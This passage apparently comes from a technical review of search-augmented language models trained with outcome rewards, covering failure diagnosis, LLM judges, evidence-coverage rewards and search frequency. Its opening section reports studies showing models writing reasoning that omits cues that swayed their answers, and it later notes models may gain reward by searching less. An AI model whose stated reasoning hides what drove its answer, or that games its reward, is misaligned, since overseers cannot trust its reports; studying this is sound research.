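Both explanations so far assume that the model works out its answer in its written reasoning. Research on the faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that models write before answering, gives reason to doubt this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an early and influential study, Miles Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the reasoning as a rationalisation of answers that came from superficial cues.

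In the same year, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues tested for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after it has in effect settled on an answer, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend much on the reasoning. The amount of post-hoc reasoning varied widely between tasks and often increased in more capable models. This gives reason to doubt that larger models will solve the problem, although a capable model that ignores its own reasoning may still write reasoning that agrees with its answer.

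A search model's answer could contradict its reasoning because the model predicts each word of the answer from everything in its context, including the question, the retrieved passages and the reasoning. It could take the answer from a passage, or from memory, while the reasoning points to something else. When the model in He and colleagues' study concluded that Nolan was born first and then answered Anguiano, it may have produced the conclusion and the answer by partly separate processes. Such processes would often give the same result, so the visible mismatches might be only a small part of the cases in which the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning.

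*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models trained with outcome rewards. If a model can learn a task without reasoning through it, training can raise accuracy and leave the reasoning vague or irrelevant. The study covered puzzles and mathematics, and search may be different because the model often can't answer correctly until it has retrieved something. But a search model could still take its answer directly from a passage, in which case the answer would depend on the evidence and not on the reasoning.

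None of this shows that the reward causes the problem. Zhou and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues to support the claim that outcome-based training often produces reasoning that doesn't match the answer. But Lanham and colleagues studied reasoning they obtained by prompting, so their results can't isolate the effect of an outcome reward.

The tests are also open to dispute. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so reasoning that leaves it out may still have helped to produce the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports a criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) that existing tests may measure how consistent a model's outputs are, not how it works internally. A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer could also be an ordinary mistake in the last few words. Post-hoc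 reasoning also doesn't explain why a model stops searching too early. But it would change what He and colleagues' labels mean, since "faulty reasoning" would describe the text the model wrote and not necessarily the cause of its wrong answer.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations are largely compatible, and different failures may have different causes. When a weak model misuses its evidence, the grounding gap also narrows, and the outcome reward becomes worse at teaching the model to search. A better model could therefore solve a problem partly caused by the reward. Yu and colleagues partly agree with the reward's critics, since they found that additional rewards, or a little fine-tuning on good examples beforehand, can make answers depend more on the reasoning. The clearest disagreement is about whether intermediate rewards would still help a strong model that has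 a good retriever and stable training.

No single paper answers all four questions in the table, so some of the predictions are inferences from the arguments above.

| Question | If the reward is to blame | If the model, retriever or training is to blame | If the answer need not come from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does outcome-reward training increase the evidence gathered? | Only where evidence clearly improves accuracy; it may fall where guesses succeed | Yes, with a capable model, a useful retriever, varied attempts and stable training | No clear prediction |
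| Does it improve the use of evidence already found? | Partly; flawed reasoning that reaches right answers survives | Yes, and more so in larger models | Answers may improve without better reasoning |
| Does the answer depend on the written reasoning? | Not reliably, because the reward never checks | Mostly; mismatches are slips that better models make less often | Often not, even when the two agree |
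| Do intermediate rewards help beyond what better models and tools give? | Yes | Little, and they may do harm | They may make the text agree with the answer without making the answer depend on it, unless they reward that dependence directly |

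## How a wrong answer is traced to its cause

To trace a wrong answer to one of the three failures, you ask four questions in order and stop at the first "no".

| Question | What a "no" means |
|---|---|
| Is the answer really wrong? | The scoring rule made the mistake |
| Was the evidence sufficient for the correct answer? | Insufficient retrieval |
| Does the reasoning use the evidence properly and reach the right conclusion? | Faulty reasoning |
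| Does the final answer match that conclusion? | Answer-reasoning mismatch |

The order matters because each question assumes a "yes" to the ones before it. If the model never retrieved the singer's birthplace, asking whether it drew the right conclusion from the evidence makes little sense. When the answer is wrong but all four questions get a "yes", one of the labels is usually mistaken, because this should otherwise happen only if the evidence supports more than one answer.

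He et al. followed roughly this order. They used a scoring rule for the first question, GPT-4o for the second and their own reading for the last two. Zhou et al. automated checks for the last two questions, but skipped the second and applied their checks to both right and wrong answers. Neither group measured how often the whole procedure leads to the wrong cause, so the only evidence of its reliability comes from tests of the separate steps.

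### Correct answers that string matching rejects

Exact match rejects many correct answers because of their wording. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), human graders marked 80.3% of GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions correct, compared with 61.8% under string matching. String matching also ranked Microsoft's Bing Chat first, whereas the human graders ranked GPT-4 first. The gap was smaller on TriviaQA, another set of simple questions (86.8% against 82.1%). *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), which did not cover multi-hop questions, found that most exact-match failures were differences in wording and that a language model was a reasonable substitute for a human grader.

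Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found a similar gap on multi-hop questions. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had sufficient evidence for a MuSiQue question, its response contained the reference answer 48.9% of the time, but an LLM grader marked 74.0% of the responses correct. The grader accepted "Jerry Buss" for "Gerald Hatten Buss" and "August 13, 1896" for "13 August 1896". It also rejected some responses that string matching wrongly accepted. One response, to a question about Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, described a series about "the forging of the Rings of Power" without naming it, and string matching accepted it because that phrase contains the title.

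The LLM grader may be too lenient, however. Its instructions include an "acceptable" category for partly correct answers, and if these were counted as correct, that leniency explains some of the gap.

How often exact match rejects a search model's correct answers depends on the question set. He et al. retrained a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and scored its answers by exact match and by GPT-4o. The respective scores were 37.4% and 50.4% on HotpotQA, 47.6% and 53.4% on 2Wiki, and 16.2% and 21.0% on MuSiQue. If GPT-4o was right, at least 21% of the exact-match failures on HotpotQA were correct answers, compared with 11% on 2Wiki and 6% on MuSiQue. Anyone who relied on exact match alone to find HotpotQA failures would then spend about a fifth of their diagnostic effort on correct answers.

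An LLM grader doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong, as it probably is for the question about the founder of Leister, because the grader checks responses against that answer.

### Whether the evidence was sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context, the text the model has to work with, sufficient for a question if it supports at least one plausible answer. An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, even if it is false. Because the definition doesn't use the reference answer, a working system could apply it before anyone knows the answer.

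The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient context for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context also includes the fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. For a multi-hop question, the context has to contain every link. You can conclude that Bob was born in New York if you know that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, but not if you know only that his mother was born there.

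Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They prompted it to list the sub-questions someone would have to answer, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, answer each one, and then give a label of 1 or 0. The prompt includes one worked example, about the year in which the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated until 2001, so the label is 1. This method suits multi-hop questions because a missing fact leaves a sub-question unanswered.

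Joren and colleagues tested the judge by having people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts without seeing the reference answers. To make the set hard, they added closely related text that didn't settle the question. Gemini's judgments matched 93.0% of the labels, and the precision and recall in the paper imply that its eight mistakes were four false positives and four false negatives. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put its true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Without the worked example, its accuracy on the set fell to 87.0%.

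Checking whether the reference answer appears in the context was right only 80.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues used nearly the same test to decide which attempts had found evidence, so they probably misclassified a fair number. Their error rate may be below one in five, because ordinary search results are less deliberately misleading. TRUE-NLI, a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, was right 82.6% of the time when given the reference answer.

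#### Showing the judge the correct answer

To explain a model's mistake, you need to know whether the retrieved passages supported the correct answer. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency does not quite capture this, since passages about a different person with the same name may be sufficient for a plausible but wrong answer.

He and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the reference answer and asked whether the context was sufficient to infer it. They kept the sub-questions and the railway example, and also told the judge to ignore its outside knowledge. They included the answer because, they report, the judge made more mistakes without it, and in particular accepted insufficient evidence more often. They don't give error rates for either version.

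Showing the answer could also bias the judge, because it is easier to see support for a conclusion you already know. Suppose a passage mentioned that Britney Spears once gave a concert in McComb, Mississippi. A judge who knew that McComb was the answer might treat the passage as evidence of her birthplace. In Joren and colleagues' test, 13% of the contexts that contained the reference answer were insufficient. The bias would make retrieval failures look like reasoning failures, which is the mistake He and colleagues were trying to prevent.

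A wrong reference answer biases the judge in the opposite direction. If a model found the real birthplace of Leister's founder, the judge would label its evidence "insufficient", because nothing it retrieved would support the reference answer, Wilhelmshaven. One could measure both effects by running the judge on the same trajectories with and without the reference answer and comparing its labels with human labels.

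He and colleagues' main result would hold even if GPT-4o made errors at the rates Joren and colleagues measured for Gemini, which accepted about 7.5% of insufficient contexts and rejected about 6.5% of sufficient ones. At those rates, the number of wrong MuSiQue answers with sufficient evidence would really be about 112 instead of 127, and insufficient retrieval would still be by far the most common failure. However, about 22 of the 127, or roughly one in six, would be mislabeled retrieval failures, which is a lot for anyone studying faulty reasoning by reading those cases.

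GPT-4o may well have made more mistakes than this, because it had to judge long trajectories that included the search model's own reasoning, whereas Gemini's test used only source text.

### Checking the reasoning and the final answer

Zhou and colleagues' evaluation belongs to a project called VERITAS, which they first posted in October 2025 and later revised. It has three checks, each with two scorers:

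- **Think-Search:** Does the query follow from the reasoning just before it? Claude Sonnet 4.5 and TRUE-NLI each score this.
- **Information-Think:** Does the reasoning after a search make use of what the search returned? Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores this, and so does a smaller model that Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate an earlier Claude's labels.
- **Think-Answer:** Does the last block of reasoning support the final answer? One scorer is a string check that looks for the answer in that block, and the other is TRUE-NLI.

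Of the three, Information-Think comes closest to testing for faulty reasoning, and Think-Answer comes closest to testing for answer-reasoning mismatch. Think-Search doesn't correspond to any one failure, although a poor query can lead to insufficient retrieval.

They applied the checks to published versions of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA, a system whose developers trained searching and answering separately. The table gives exact-match accuracy and the share of cases that passed each check. "NQ" stands for Natural Questions. Where a cell has two numbers, the second comes from TRUE-NLI.

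| Questions | Model | Exact match | Information-Think (Claude) | Think-Search (Claude / NLI) | Think-Answer (string / NLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search-R1 7B | 0.480 | 0.685 | 0.935 / 0.951 | 0.808 / 0.583 |
| NQ | Search-R1 7B, format-trained | 0.488 | 0.241 | 0.906 / 0.923 | 0.032 / 0.015 |
| NQ | ReSearch 7B Base | 0.396 | 0.707 | 0.869 / 0.885 | 0.877 / 0.836 |
| NQ | ReSearch 7B Instruct | 0.415 | 0.692 | 0.808 / 0.583 | 0.742 / 0.739 |
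| NQ | DeSA 3B | 0.375 | 0.182 | 0.705 / 0.734 | 0.452 / 0.726 |
| NQ | DeSA 7B | 0.468 | 0.255 | 0.627 / 0.584 | 0.575 / 0.427 |
| HotpotQA | Search-R1 7B | 0.433 | 0.564 | 0.817 / 0.767 | 0.774 / 0.461 |
| HotpotQA | Search-R1 7B, format-trained | 0.436 | 0.236 | 0.827 / 0.719 | 0.122 / 0.022 |
| HotpotQA | ReSearch 7B Base | 0.406 | 0.586 | 0.808 / 0.752 | 0.912 / 0.813 |
| HotpotQA | ReSearch 7B Instruct | 0.435 | 0.567 | 0.715 / 0.616 | 0.846 / 0.577 |
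| HotpotQA | DeSA 3B | 0.352 | 0.081 | 0.361 / 0.636 | 0.688 / 0.764 |
| HotpotQA | DeSA 7B | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.256 / 0.162 | 0.485 / 0.378 |

Accuracy predicts the other scores poorly. On HotpotQA, DeSA 7B was almost as accurate as Search-R1 (0.424 against 0.433), but it passed Information-Think far less often (0.160 against 0.564). On Think-Search, Claude accepted only 26% of the larger DeSA model's queries for HotpotQA, although Zhou and colleagues write that all the models scored highly on this measure. The Think-Search scores for ReSearch Instruct on NQ, 0.808 and 0.583, are the same as the Think-Answer scores for Search-R1, so one pair may be a copying error.

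Zhou and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards fail to encourage faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that follows from the evidence and leads to the answer. The table can't establish this because, like He and colleagues' counts, it lacks an untrained model for comparison. Outcome rewards also aren't the only influence on these models. The lowest scores are those of DeSA, which its developers presented as going beyond outcome rewards, and a version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded for correct format.

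#### What the Information-Think score measures

Zhou and colleagues define good reasoning after a search as a valid synthesis, summary or deduction from the new passages, but they prompted Claude to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. A model that read two birth years and compared them the wrong way round should pass, because it considered the information, while one that ignored an irrelevant passage and went straight to a better query might fail, even though it did nothing wrong. Search-R1's score of 0.564 on HotpotQA therefore doesn't mean that 44% of its reasoning was faulty.

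Their own example of a failure shows how hard the label is to apply. The question asks for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Search-R1 retrieved a passage about the banker Walter E. Sachs, which says he was born to Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The model wrote that the results were mostly about Walter Sachs and contained nothing about Louisa Goldman's husband or his title. It then repeated the same query and answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs.

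Zhou and colleagues say that the reasoning clearly contradicts the evidence. This is half right, because the passage names her husband but doesn't give his title. The model's summary of the passage also shows that it considered the passage, so this example could pass under the prompt's wording.

The example also shows a weakness in the four-question procedure, which finds the first condition that the whole trajectory fails to meet. That may not be the model's first mistake. Here the procedure stops at the second question, and the result is insufficient retrieval. But the evidence was insufficient partly because the model misread the passage. If it had picked out Samuel Sachs, it could have searched for him next.

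### An accurate model that almost never passes Think-Answer

The format-trained version of Search-R1, from a later study by Jin, Yoon and colleagues, has the highest exact-match score in the table, 0.488 on NQ. But its final answer appeared in the last block of reasoning only 3.2% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues read some of the model's trajectories to find out why. The model often issued another query without writing anything about the passages it had just received. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the turn limit, when the software forced it to answer. The last block of reasoning was therefore often just a statement of what to look for, such as "I need to find out who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics." A block like that can't contain the answer unless the question already does.

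The model hadn't reached any conclusion that its answer could contradict, so this behaviour isn't an answer-reasoning mismatch. The model must have taken its answers from the passages or from memory without writing down how. This fits the view that a search model's answer doesn't have to come from its written reasoning. It also means a low Think-Answer score can't be read as a count of contradictions.

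Zhou and colleagues suggest that the format reward may improve accuracy but make reasoning less consistent. Only the loss of consistency is clear. The format-trained model beats ordinary Search-R1 on NQ by 0.8 percentage points, or about 29 questions out of 3,610. When Zhou and colleagues ran both models again on their own machines, the format-trained model led by 1.2 points on NQ and trailed by 0.7 on HotpotQA.

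### Agreement between scorers

The simplest measure of reliability is how often two scorers agree on the same cases. Claude and TRUE-NLI agreed on 94.7% of Search-R1's Think-Search labels on NQ. This is weak evidence of reliability, because both scorers accepted nearly every query and so would have agreed on most cases by chance.

Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

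$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two labels, chance agreement is $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the average share of cases that the scorers accept. Claude accepted 93.5% of the queries and TRUE-NLI accepted 95.1%, so $p$ is 0.943 and $P_e$ is about 89%. The scorers' agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most about 11 percentage points.

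Zhou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.058 and explain that kappa tends to be low when almost every case has the same label. That is generally true, but their figures are inconsistent. An agreement of 94.7% would give a kappa of about 0.51. For kappa to be 0.058, the scorers would have to agree only about 90% of the time or accept about 97% of the queries. The other Think-Search figures for Search-R1 are also inconsistent, while those for DeSA are consistent. Perhaps Zhou and colleagues calculated the figures from different samples, or one of the figures is wrong.

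The scorers' high overall agreement doesn't show that they agree about bad queries. If the acceptance rates and the 94.7% are correct, about 3% of queries were rejected by both scorers and about 5% by only one. So when one scorer rejected a query, the other usually accepted it. If instead the kappa of 0.058 is correct, the overlap was even smaller. The check can show that most of Search-R1's queries follow from its reasoning, but it can't reliably identify the ones that don't.

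The two scorers for Think-Answer often disagreed. They agreed on 75.6% of Search-R1's NQ answers (kappa 0.456) and 68.0% of its HotpotQA answers (kappa 0.385). For DeSA 3B on NQ, they agreed on fewer than half the answers, and kappa was slightly below zero. Zhou and colleagues found that TRUE-NLI often rejected sound pairs of reasoning and answer because the answers were so short. It tests whether a statement follows from the reasoning, and a bare name isn't a statement. They therefore adopted the string check as their standard.

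### How far to trust an LLM judge

In Zhou et al., one author labelled 100 examples by hand for Information-Think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels matched the author's on 85 of them (kappa 0.699), Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 87 (0.739), and the smaller imitation model's on 91 (0.819). Surprisingly, the imitation model did better than the model whose labels it had learned from, but only by six examples.

Zhou and colleagues also ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same 3,000 cases, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable. It gave the same label 92.0% of the time, so about one label in twelve depends on chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the original labels 91.5% of the time, so switching to a newer judge made about as much difference as rerunning the old one.

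The scores also vary within the paper. On HotpotQA, the format-trained model's string-check score for Think-Answer is 0.122 in one table and 0.235 in another. The string check is deterministic, so the trajectories or the questions must have differed. Differences of a few points between models in this evaluation are therefore not worth interpreting.

### Which failures are easiest to label

Labels for insufficient retrieval are the most reliable. Whether the evidence contains the facts that the answer needs is a fairly clear question, and a judge matched human labels on it 93% of the time in a deliberately difficult test set. The main doubt is whether this accuracy carries over to full search trajectories and to a judge that can see the answer.

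Faulty reasoning is harder to label because, in practice, it is whatever remains after you rule out scoring errors, insufficient retrieval and mismatches. Mistakes in those earlier checks therefore get counted as faulty reasoning too. The hand-labelled examples for Information-Think don't help much, because that check mainly finds reasoning that ignores the evidence, not reasoning that misinterprets it. SeekBench, a benchmark of expert-annotated search trajectories, examines the reasoning steps more directly.

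Answer-reasoning mismatch has the least reliable labels, although it should be the easiest failure for a person to spot. A reader can easily see the contradiction in the trajectory about Dennis E. Nolan and Humberto Anguiano, but the string check would pass the answer, "Humberto Anguiano", because the last block of reasoning mentions both men. The check also wrongly flags the format-trained model's answers as mismatches, though they don't contradict anything. The only human labels are He and colleagues' few cases, at least one of which is doubtful. A better test would be to hide the final answer, ask a reader which answer the reasoning supports, and compare the two.

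## Answering without enough evidence

A search model can end up without enough evidence in several ways. It may mistake a passage about a different person or company for the evidence it needs, as happened with the founder of Leister. It may stop after finding only part of the evidence, or answer from memory, with or without searching first. It may also search sensibly in a collection that doesn't contain the fact.

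*Eval-RAR* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model stopping its search too early. The question was when the person who gave the Checkers speech died. Search-R1 had already identified the speaker as Richard Nixon, but it searched for "person who gave the Checkers speech died" and got three passages about the speech. It then answered 23 September 1952, the date of the speech. A model that Yu and colleagues trained ran a second search using Nixon's name and found the right date, 22 April 1994.

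Misleading passages can also cause a model to stop searching early. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested three search models with "echoes", passages that repeat a claim without being the primary evidence on it. With one echo in the collection, 53–72% of attempts reached the primary evidence, depending on the model. With eight, only 20–31% did, because the echoes filled the top search results and the models stopped looking. The models agreed with the echoes in 70–85% of attempts that missed the primary evidence, compared with 25–34% of attempts that found it. Once they had the primary evidence, then, the models were fairly good at weighing conflicting passages. This suggests that *CP-Search* (Wang, Li and Tang, 2026) oversimplifies in claiming that language models tend to treat retrieved text as completely correct.

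Answering from memory is harder to spot, because a model can run a normal-looking search and then ignore the results. When the collection lacks the needed fact, more searching won't help, even with reasonable queries, and the best response is to say that the evidence is missing.

Estimates of how often models answer without enough evidence vary widely. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a SeekBench result in which search models trained by reinforcement learning did so in 76.5% of trajectories. In He and colleagues' study, the share was 28% on 2Wiki and 56% on MuSiQue, counting both right and wrong answers. The models, questions and standards for enough evidence differ, so no single rate applies to search models in general.

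### Measuring how much evidence a model found

Evidence coverage is the share of a question's annotated supporting facts that the model has retrieved. Unlike a yes-or-no judgement of sufficiency, it distinguishes a model that found two of three necessary facts from one that found nothing. Measuring it requires questions with annotated evidence, so Huang and colleagues built 15,200, 14,000 for training and 1,200 for analysis. They took pairs of entities that appear together in a Wikipedia sentence and have a known relation in Wikidata, and combined these relations into questions with one to four steps. For each question, they recorded the subquestions, the passages that answer them, and which subquestions depend on the answers to others.

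A subquestion counts as covered when the retriever has returned every passage that its annotation requires. If $V$ is the set of subquestions, and $c_v$ is 1 when subquestion $v$ counts as covered and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} c_v$$

A stricter version counts a subquestion only if the model has also covered the ones it depends on. For the question about the dynasty of a Burmese king's father, the model's first query, "Burma monarch 1171-1174 father king dynasty", covered two of the three facts, the king's identity and Narathu's dynasty, but not that Narathu was the king's father. Coverage was 0.67, but only 0.33 with prerequisites, because the fact about the dynasty depends on the missing one. If a later search found the missing fact, both measures would rise to 1.

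The stricter measure is closer to what the model can justify, but it rarely differs from plain coverage. Plain coverage exceeded it at some point in only 310 of 7,680 training trajectories (4%).

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on the 14,000 questions using GRPO. The outcome reward was the answer's F1 score. On the other 1,200 questions, the trained model retrieved none of the annotated evidence for 616 (51%) and all of it for only 142 (12%). Its average coverage was 27.5%.

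These numbers make the model look worse than it was, because low coverage doesn't always mean insufficient evidence. One question was where an American historian of visual media had been a professor since 1966. On its third search, the model found a passage that identified him as Robert A. Rosenstone and named the California Institute of Technology. This was enough to answer correctly, but coverage was only 0.5 because the annotation also required a separate passage about his career. The software also limited the model to four turns, so it could search at most three times before answering, and each search returned three passages of about 100 words. These limits probably explain some of the shortfall on three- and four-step questions.

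### Rewarding the query that found the evidence

If the outcome reward partly causes models to miss evidence, rewarding the evidence directly should help. Huang and colleagues tested this with the same model, questions, retriever and training budget, using two kinds of evidence reward. The simpler one adds a quarter of the coverage to the final score, so everything the model wrote in the attempt shares the credit. The other keeps the outcome reward unchanged and gives extra credit only to the words of the query that found new evidence.

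The method calculates that extra credit by comparing the new evidence from each attempt's first query with what the other attempts' first queries found, and it does the same for later queries. A query gets positive credit if it found more than average and negative credit if it found less. Finding the same passage again doesn't count as new evidence. The extra credit can outweigh the outcome advantage, so training can reinforce a useful query even in an attempt that ended with a wrong answer.

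They also tried a cruder signal, answer match, which checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. The table gives average F1 on seven standard question sets. The model trained only on outcomes averaged 51.25.

| Signal | Added to the attempt's total reward | Credited to the query | Credited to shuffled queries | Credited to the query, tied groups only | Credited to the query, other groups only |
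|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 | 52.07 | 54.02 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 | 51.32 | 52.07 |

Crediting the query for plain coverage worked best. It raised F1 by 4.8 points on the multi-hop sets (46.26 to 51.07) and by 1.2 on the simpler ones (56.65 to 57.88). Of the 1,200 annotated questions, the number for which the model found no evidence fell from 616 to 551 (46%), and the number for which it found all the evidence rose from 142 to 167. Average coverage rose to 32.0%. The reward therefore affects how much evidence the model gathers, but most of the problem remained.

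The extra reward doesn't seem to have improved how well the model used its evidence. When Huang and colleagues grouped questions by coverage, the two models had similar F1 at each level. This comparison is rough because each model's groups contain different questions.

The shuffled condition tests whether it matters which query gets the credit. The method calculated the same amounts of credit as before, then redistributed them at random among the queries that different attempts made at the same search step. F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22, so about two thirds of the 3.1-point gain depended on crediting the right query. The remaining third may be partly an artefact, since the shuffle sometimes left credit with the right query. With answer match, shuffled credit was worse than no credit.

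The last two columns compare crediting queries only in tied groups, where all five attempts at a question got the same score, with crediting them only in the other groups. Coverage helped less in tied groups (52.07) than in the others (54.02, almost the full gain), even though the outcome reward gave no signal in tied groups. Part of the reason is that each restriction reduces the total amount of credit.

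Another explanation is that a reward for evidence can't teach the model much about a question when none of its attempts finds any. Huang and colleagues sampled 768 groups of attempts saved from short training runs. In 183 of these groups, every attempt scored zero, and the attempts differed in coverage with prerequisites in only 35 of those. In the other 148, all the attempts had made equal progress, which in many cases was presumably none.

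Some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. Plain coverage beat the stricter version by 1.4 points when credited to the query, which is surprising because the two signals differed in only 4% of trajectories. Huang and colleagues report one final model per condition, and they also used the seven question sets to guide development, which may inflate the results a little. The advantage over outcome-only training is more convincing because all six combinations of signal and placement showed it.

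### Information self-locking

One reason an outcome reward can fail to teach good queries is that a query helps only if the model then uses the results properly. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can trap a model. If the model uses information badly, its informative questions get little more reward than its useless ones, so training doesn't reinforce them. It then keeps asking useless questions and gets little information from which it could learn to reason better. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the grounding gap is close to zero.

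Zou and colleagues express this mathematically with two quantities. $I$ measures how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the model's questions, and $C$ measures how much the model's own beliefs improve as it receives answers. When both are small, one training update can increase them by at most roughly

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the task. The first inequality means that a model can't learn to ask better questions faster than its use of the answers allows. If $I$ and $C$ are both near zero, neither can grow quickly. The proof relies on several assumptions about how rewards and beliefs behave, and it can't tell us whether a real model starts in this region.

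The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem, though they use interactive questioning rather than document search. In one task, the model must infer how much a simulated user values different attributes by asking which of two items the user prefers. A question is uninformative if one item is better on every attribute, because the user would choose that item however much they value each one. In another task, MediQ, the model reads a short description of a patient, asks a simulated patient questions, and chooses a diagnosis from a list.

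Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these tasks with an outcome reward. The reward rose, but the information the model obtained per turn stayed flat or fell. To test whether poor reasoning was hiding the value of good questions, they kept the questions and replies fixed and had either the model or a stronger system interpret them. Informative questions correlated much more strongly with reward when the stronger system interpreted the exchanges, as the theory predicts.

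They also replaced every reply from the MediQ patient with "Unknown". The untrained model's accuracy fell from 41.25% to 30.50%, and the trained model's from 61.00% to 55.50%. Training had therefore raised accuracy by about 20 points when the patient answered and by 25 when the patient revealed nothing. The model had learned mainly to diagnose from the initial description, which is much like a search model learning to answer from memory. (The trained model presumably differs from the one in the main results, which scored 50.50% on MediQ.)

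Their remedy, AREW, shifts credit within an attempt towards turns that produced new information. Its full form also favours turns after which the model became more confident in the correct answer. It raised the MediQ score from 50.50 to 61.25, and one preference task's score from 18.33 to 80.33. However, these gains don't depend only on accurate turn labels. When Zou and colleagues reversed half the labels at random, which left them uninformative, the preference task still scored 30.3. Reversing 10% gave 40.0 but reversing 20% gave 65.0, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

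Document search may be less prone to locking because a retrieved passage often states the answer outright, so even a weak reasoner gains from finding it. Search-R1 and ReSearch also searched more as training progressed, whereas a locked model stops seeking information. But in training records shown by Yu and colleagues, a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 stayed at about one search per attempt. That could be locking, or it could be because nearly half of its training questions came from Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough.

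Huang and colleagues' results fit only half of the theory. Rewarding informative queries directly made the model find more evidence. But if poor information had also been limiting its reasoning, the extra evidence should have helped the model use what it found better, and there was little sign that it did.

### Searching too much

Models sometimes skip searches they need and sometimes run searches they don't need, so making them search more can only help with the first problem. Researchers call the first under-search and the second over-search. *HiPRAG* (2025) introduced detectors for both. It splits a trajectory into steps, each ending in a short conclusion. For a step with a search, the detector generates the conclusion again without the retrieved passages and counts the step as over-search if the result is the same. For a step without a search, the detector checks the conclusion and counts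 the step as under-search if the conclusion is incorrect. The over-search rate is the share of search steps that are flagged, and the under-search rate is the share of non-search steps that are flagged.

A low under-search rate doesn't mean a model gathers enough evidence. A model that searched for the wrong person at every step would have no under-search, because it would have no steps without a search. The detector could also flag a model that had both directors' birth years and compared them incorrectly, even though another search wouldn't have helped.

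Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) object in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* that a correct conclusion may be a lucky guess. If a model named Britney Spears without seeing the passage about the perfume, HiPRAG would treat the search as redundant, even if the model would have named someone else on the next try. Sun and colleagues instead estimate a conclusion's reliability from the probability the model assigns to its words. They convert this into an expected accuracy using a curve fitted to 50,000 search decisions, with 32 sampled conclusions for each. They then value a search by how much the retrieved passages change the expected accuracy. This method is less sensitive to a single lucky guess, although a model can still assign high probability to a wrong conclusion.

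They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a reward based on these estimates and compared it with their reimplementation of HiPRAG. Their model made 21% fewer searches on simple questions (1.19 against 1.51 per question) and 7% more on multi-hop questions (2.23 against 2.09). It was also more accurate, with an average cover exact match of 69.3% against 67.2%. So a model may search too much on simple questions and too little on hard ones, and a general penalty or bonus for searching would fix one problem by making the other worse. *SAAS* (2026) avoids a general penalty by comparing attempts with search switched on and off to identify which questions need searching. It also delays the penalty until the model has learned to reason, because otherwise the model may earn rewards just by searching less.

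How much evidence a model finds depends on the quality of its queries as well as the number of searches. In Huang and colleagues' study, the model trained only on outcomes averaged 2.45 searches per question, and the one trained with credit for coverage averaged 2.55. At the first model's rate of about 11 points of coverage per search, the extra tenth of a search would have added about one point. Coverage rose by 4.5 points, so most of the improvement must have come from better queries. On the question about Rosenstone, the outcome-only model found him on its third search and the other model on its first.

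In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), accuracy was highest at two searches on all four multi-hop sets and under each of three outcome rewards. Of the attempts that finished with two searches, 34–39% were exactly right. The paper rightly presents this as a description and not as proof that a third search does harm, because harder questions tend to take more searches and attempts that hit the turn limit scored zero automatically. Hitting the limit was the main reason the model trained on exact match alone scored lower.

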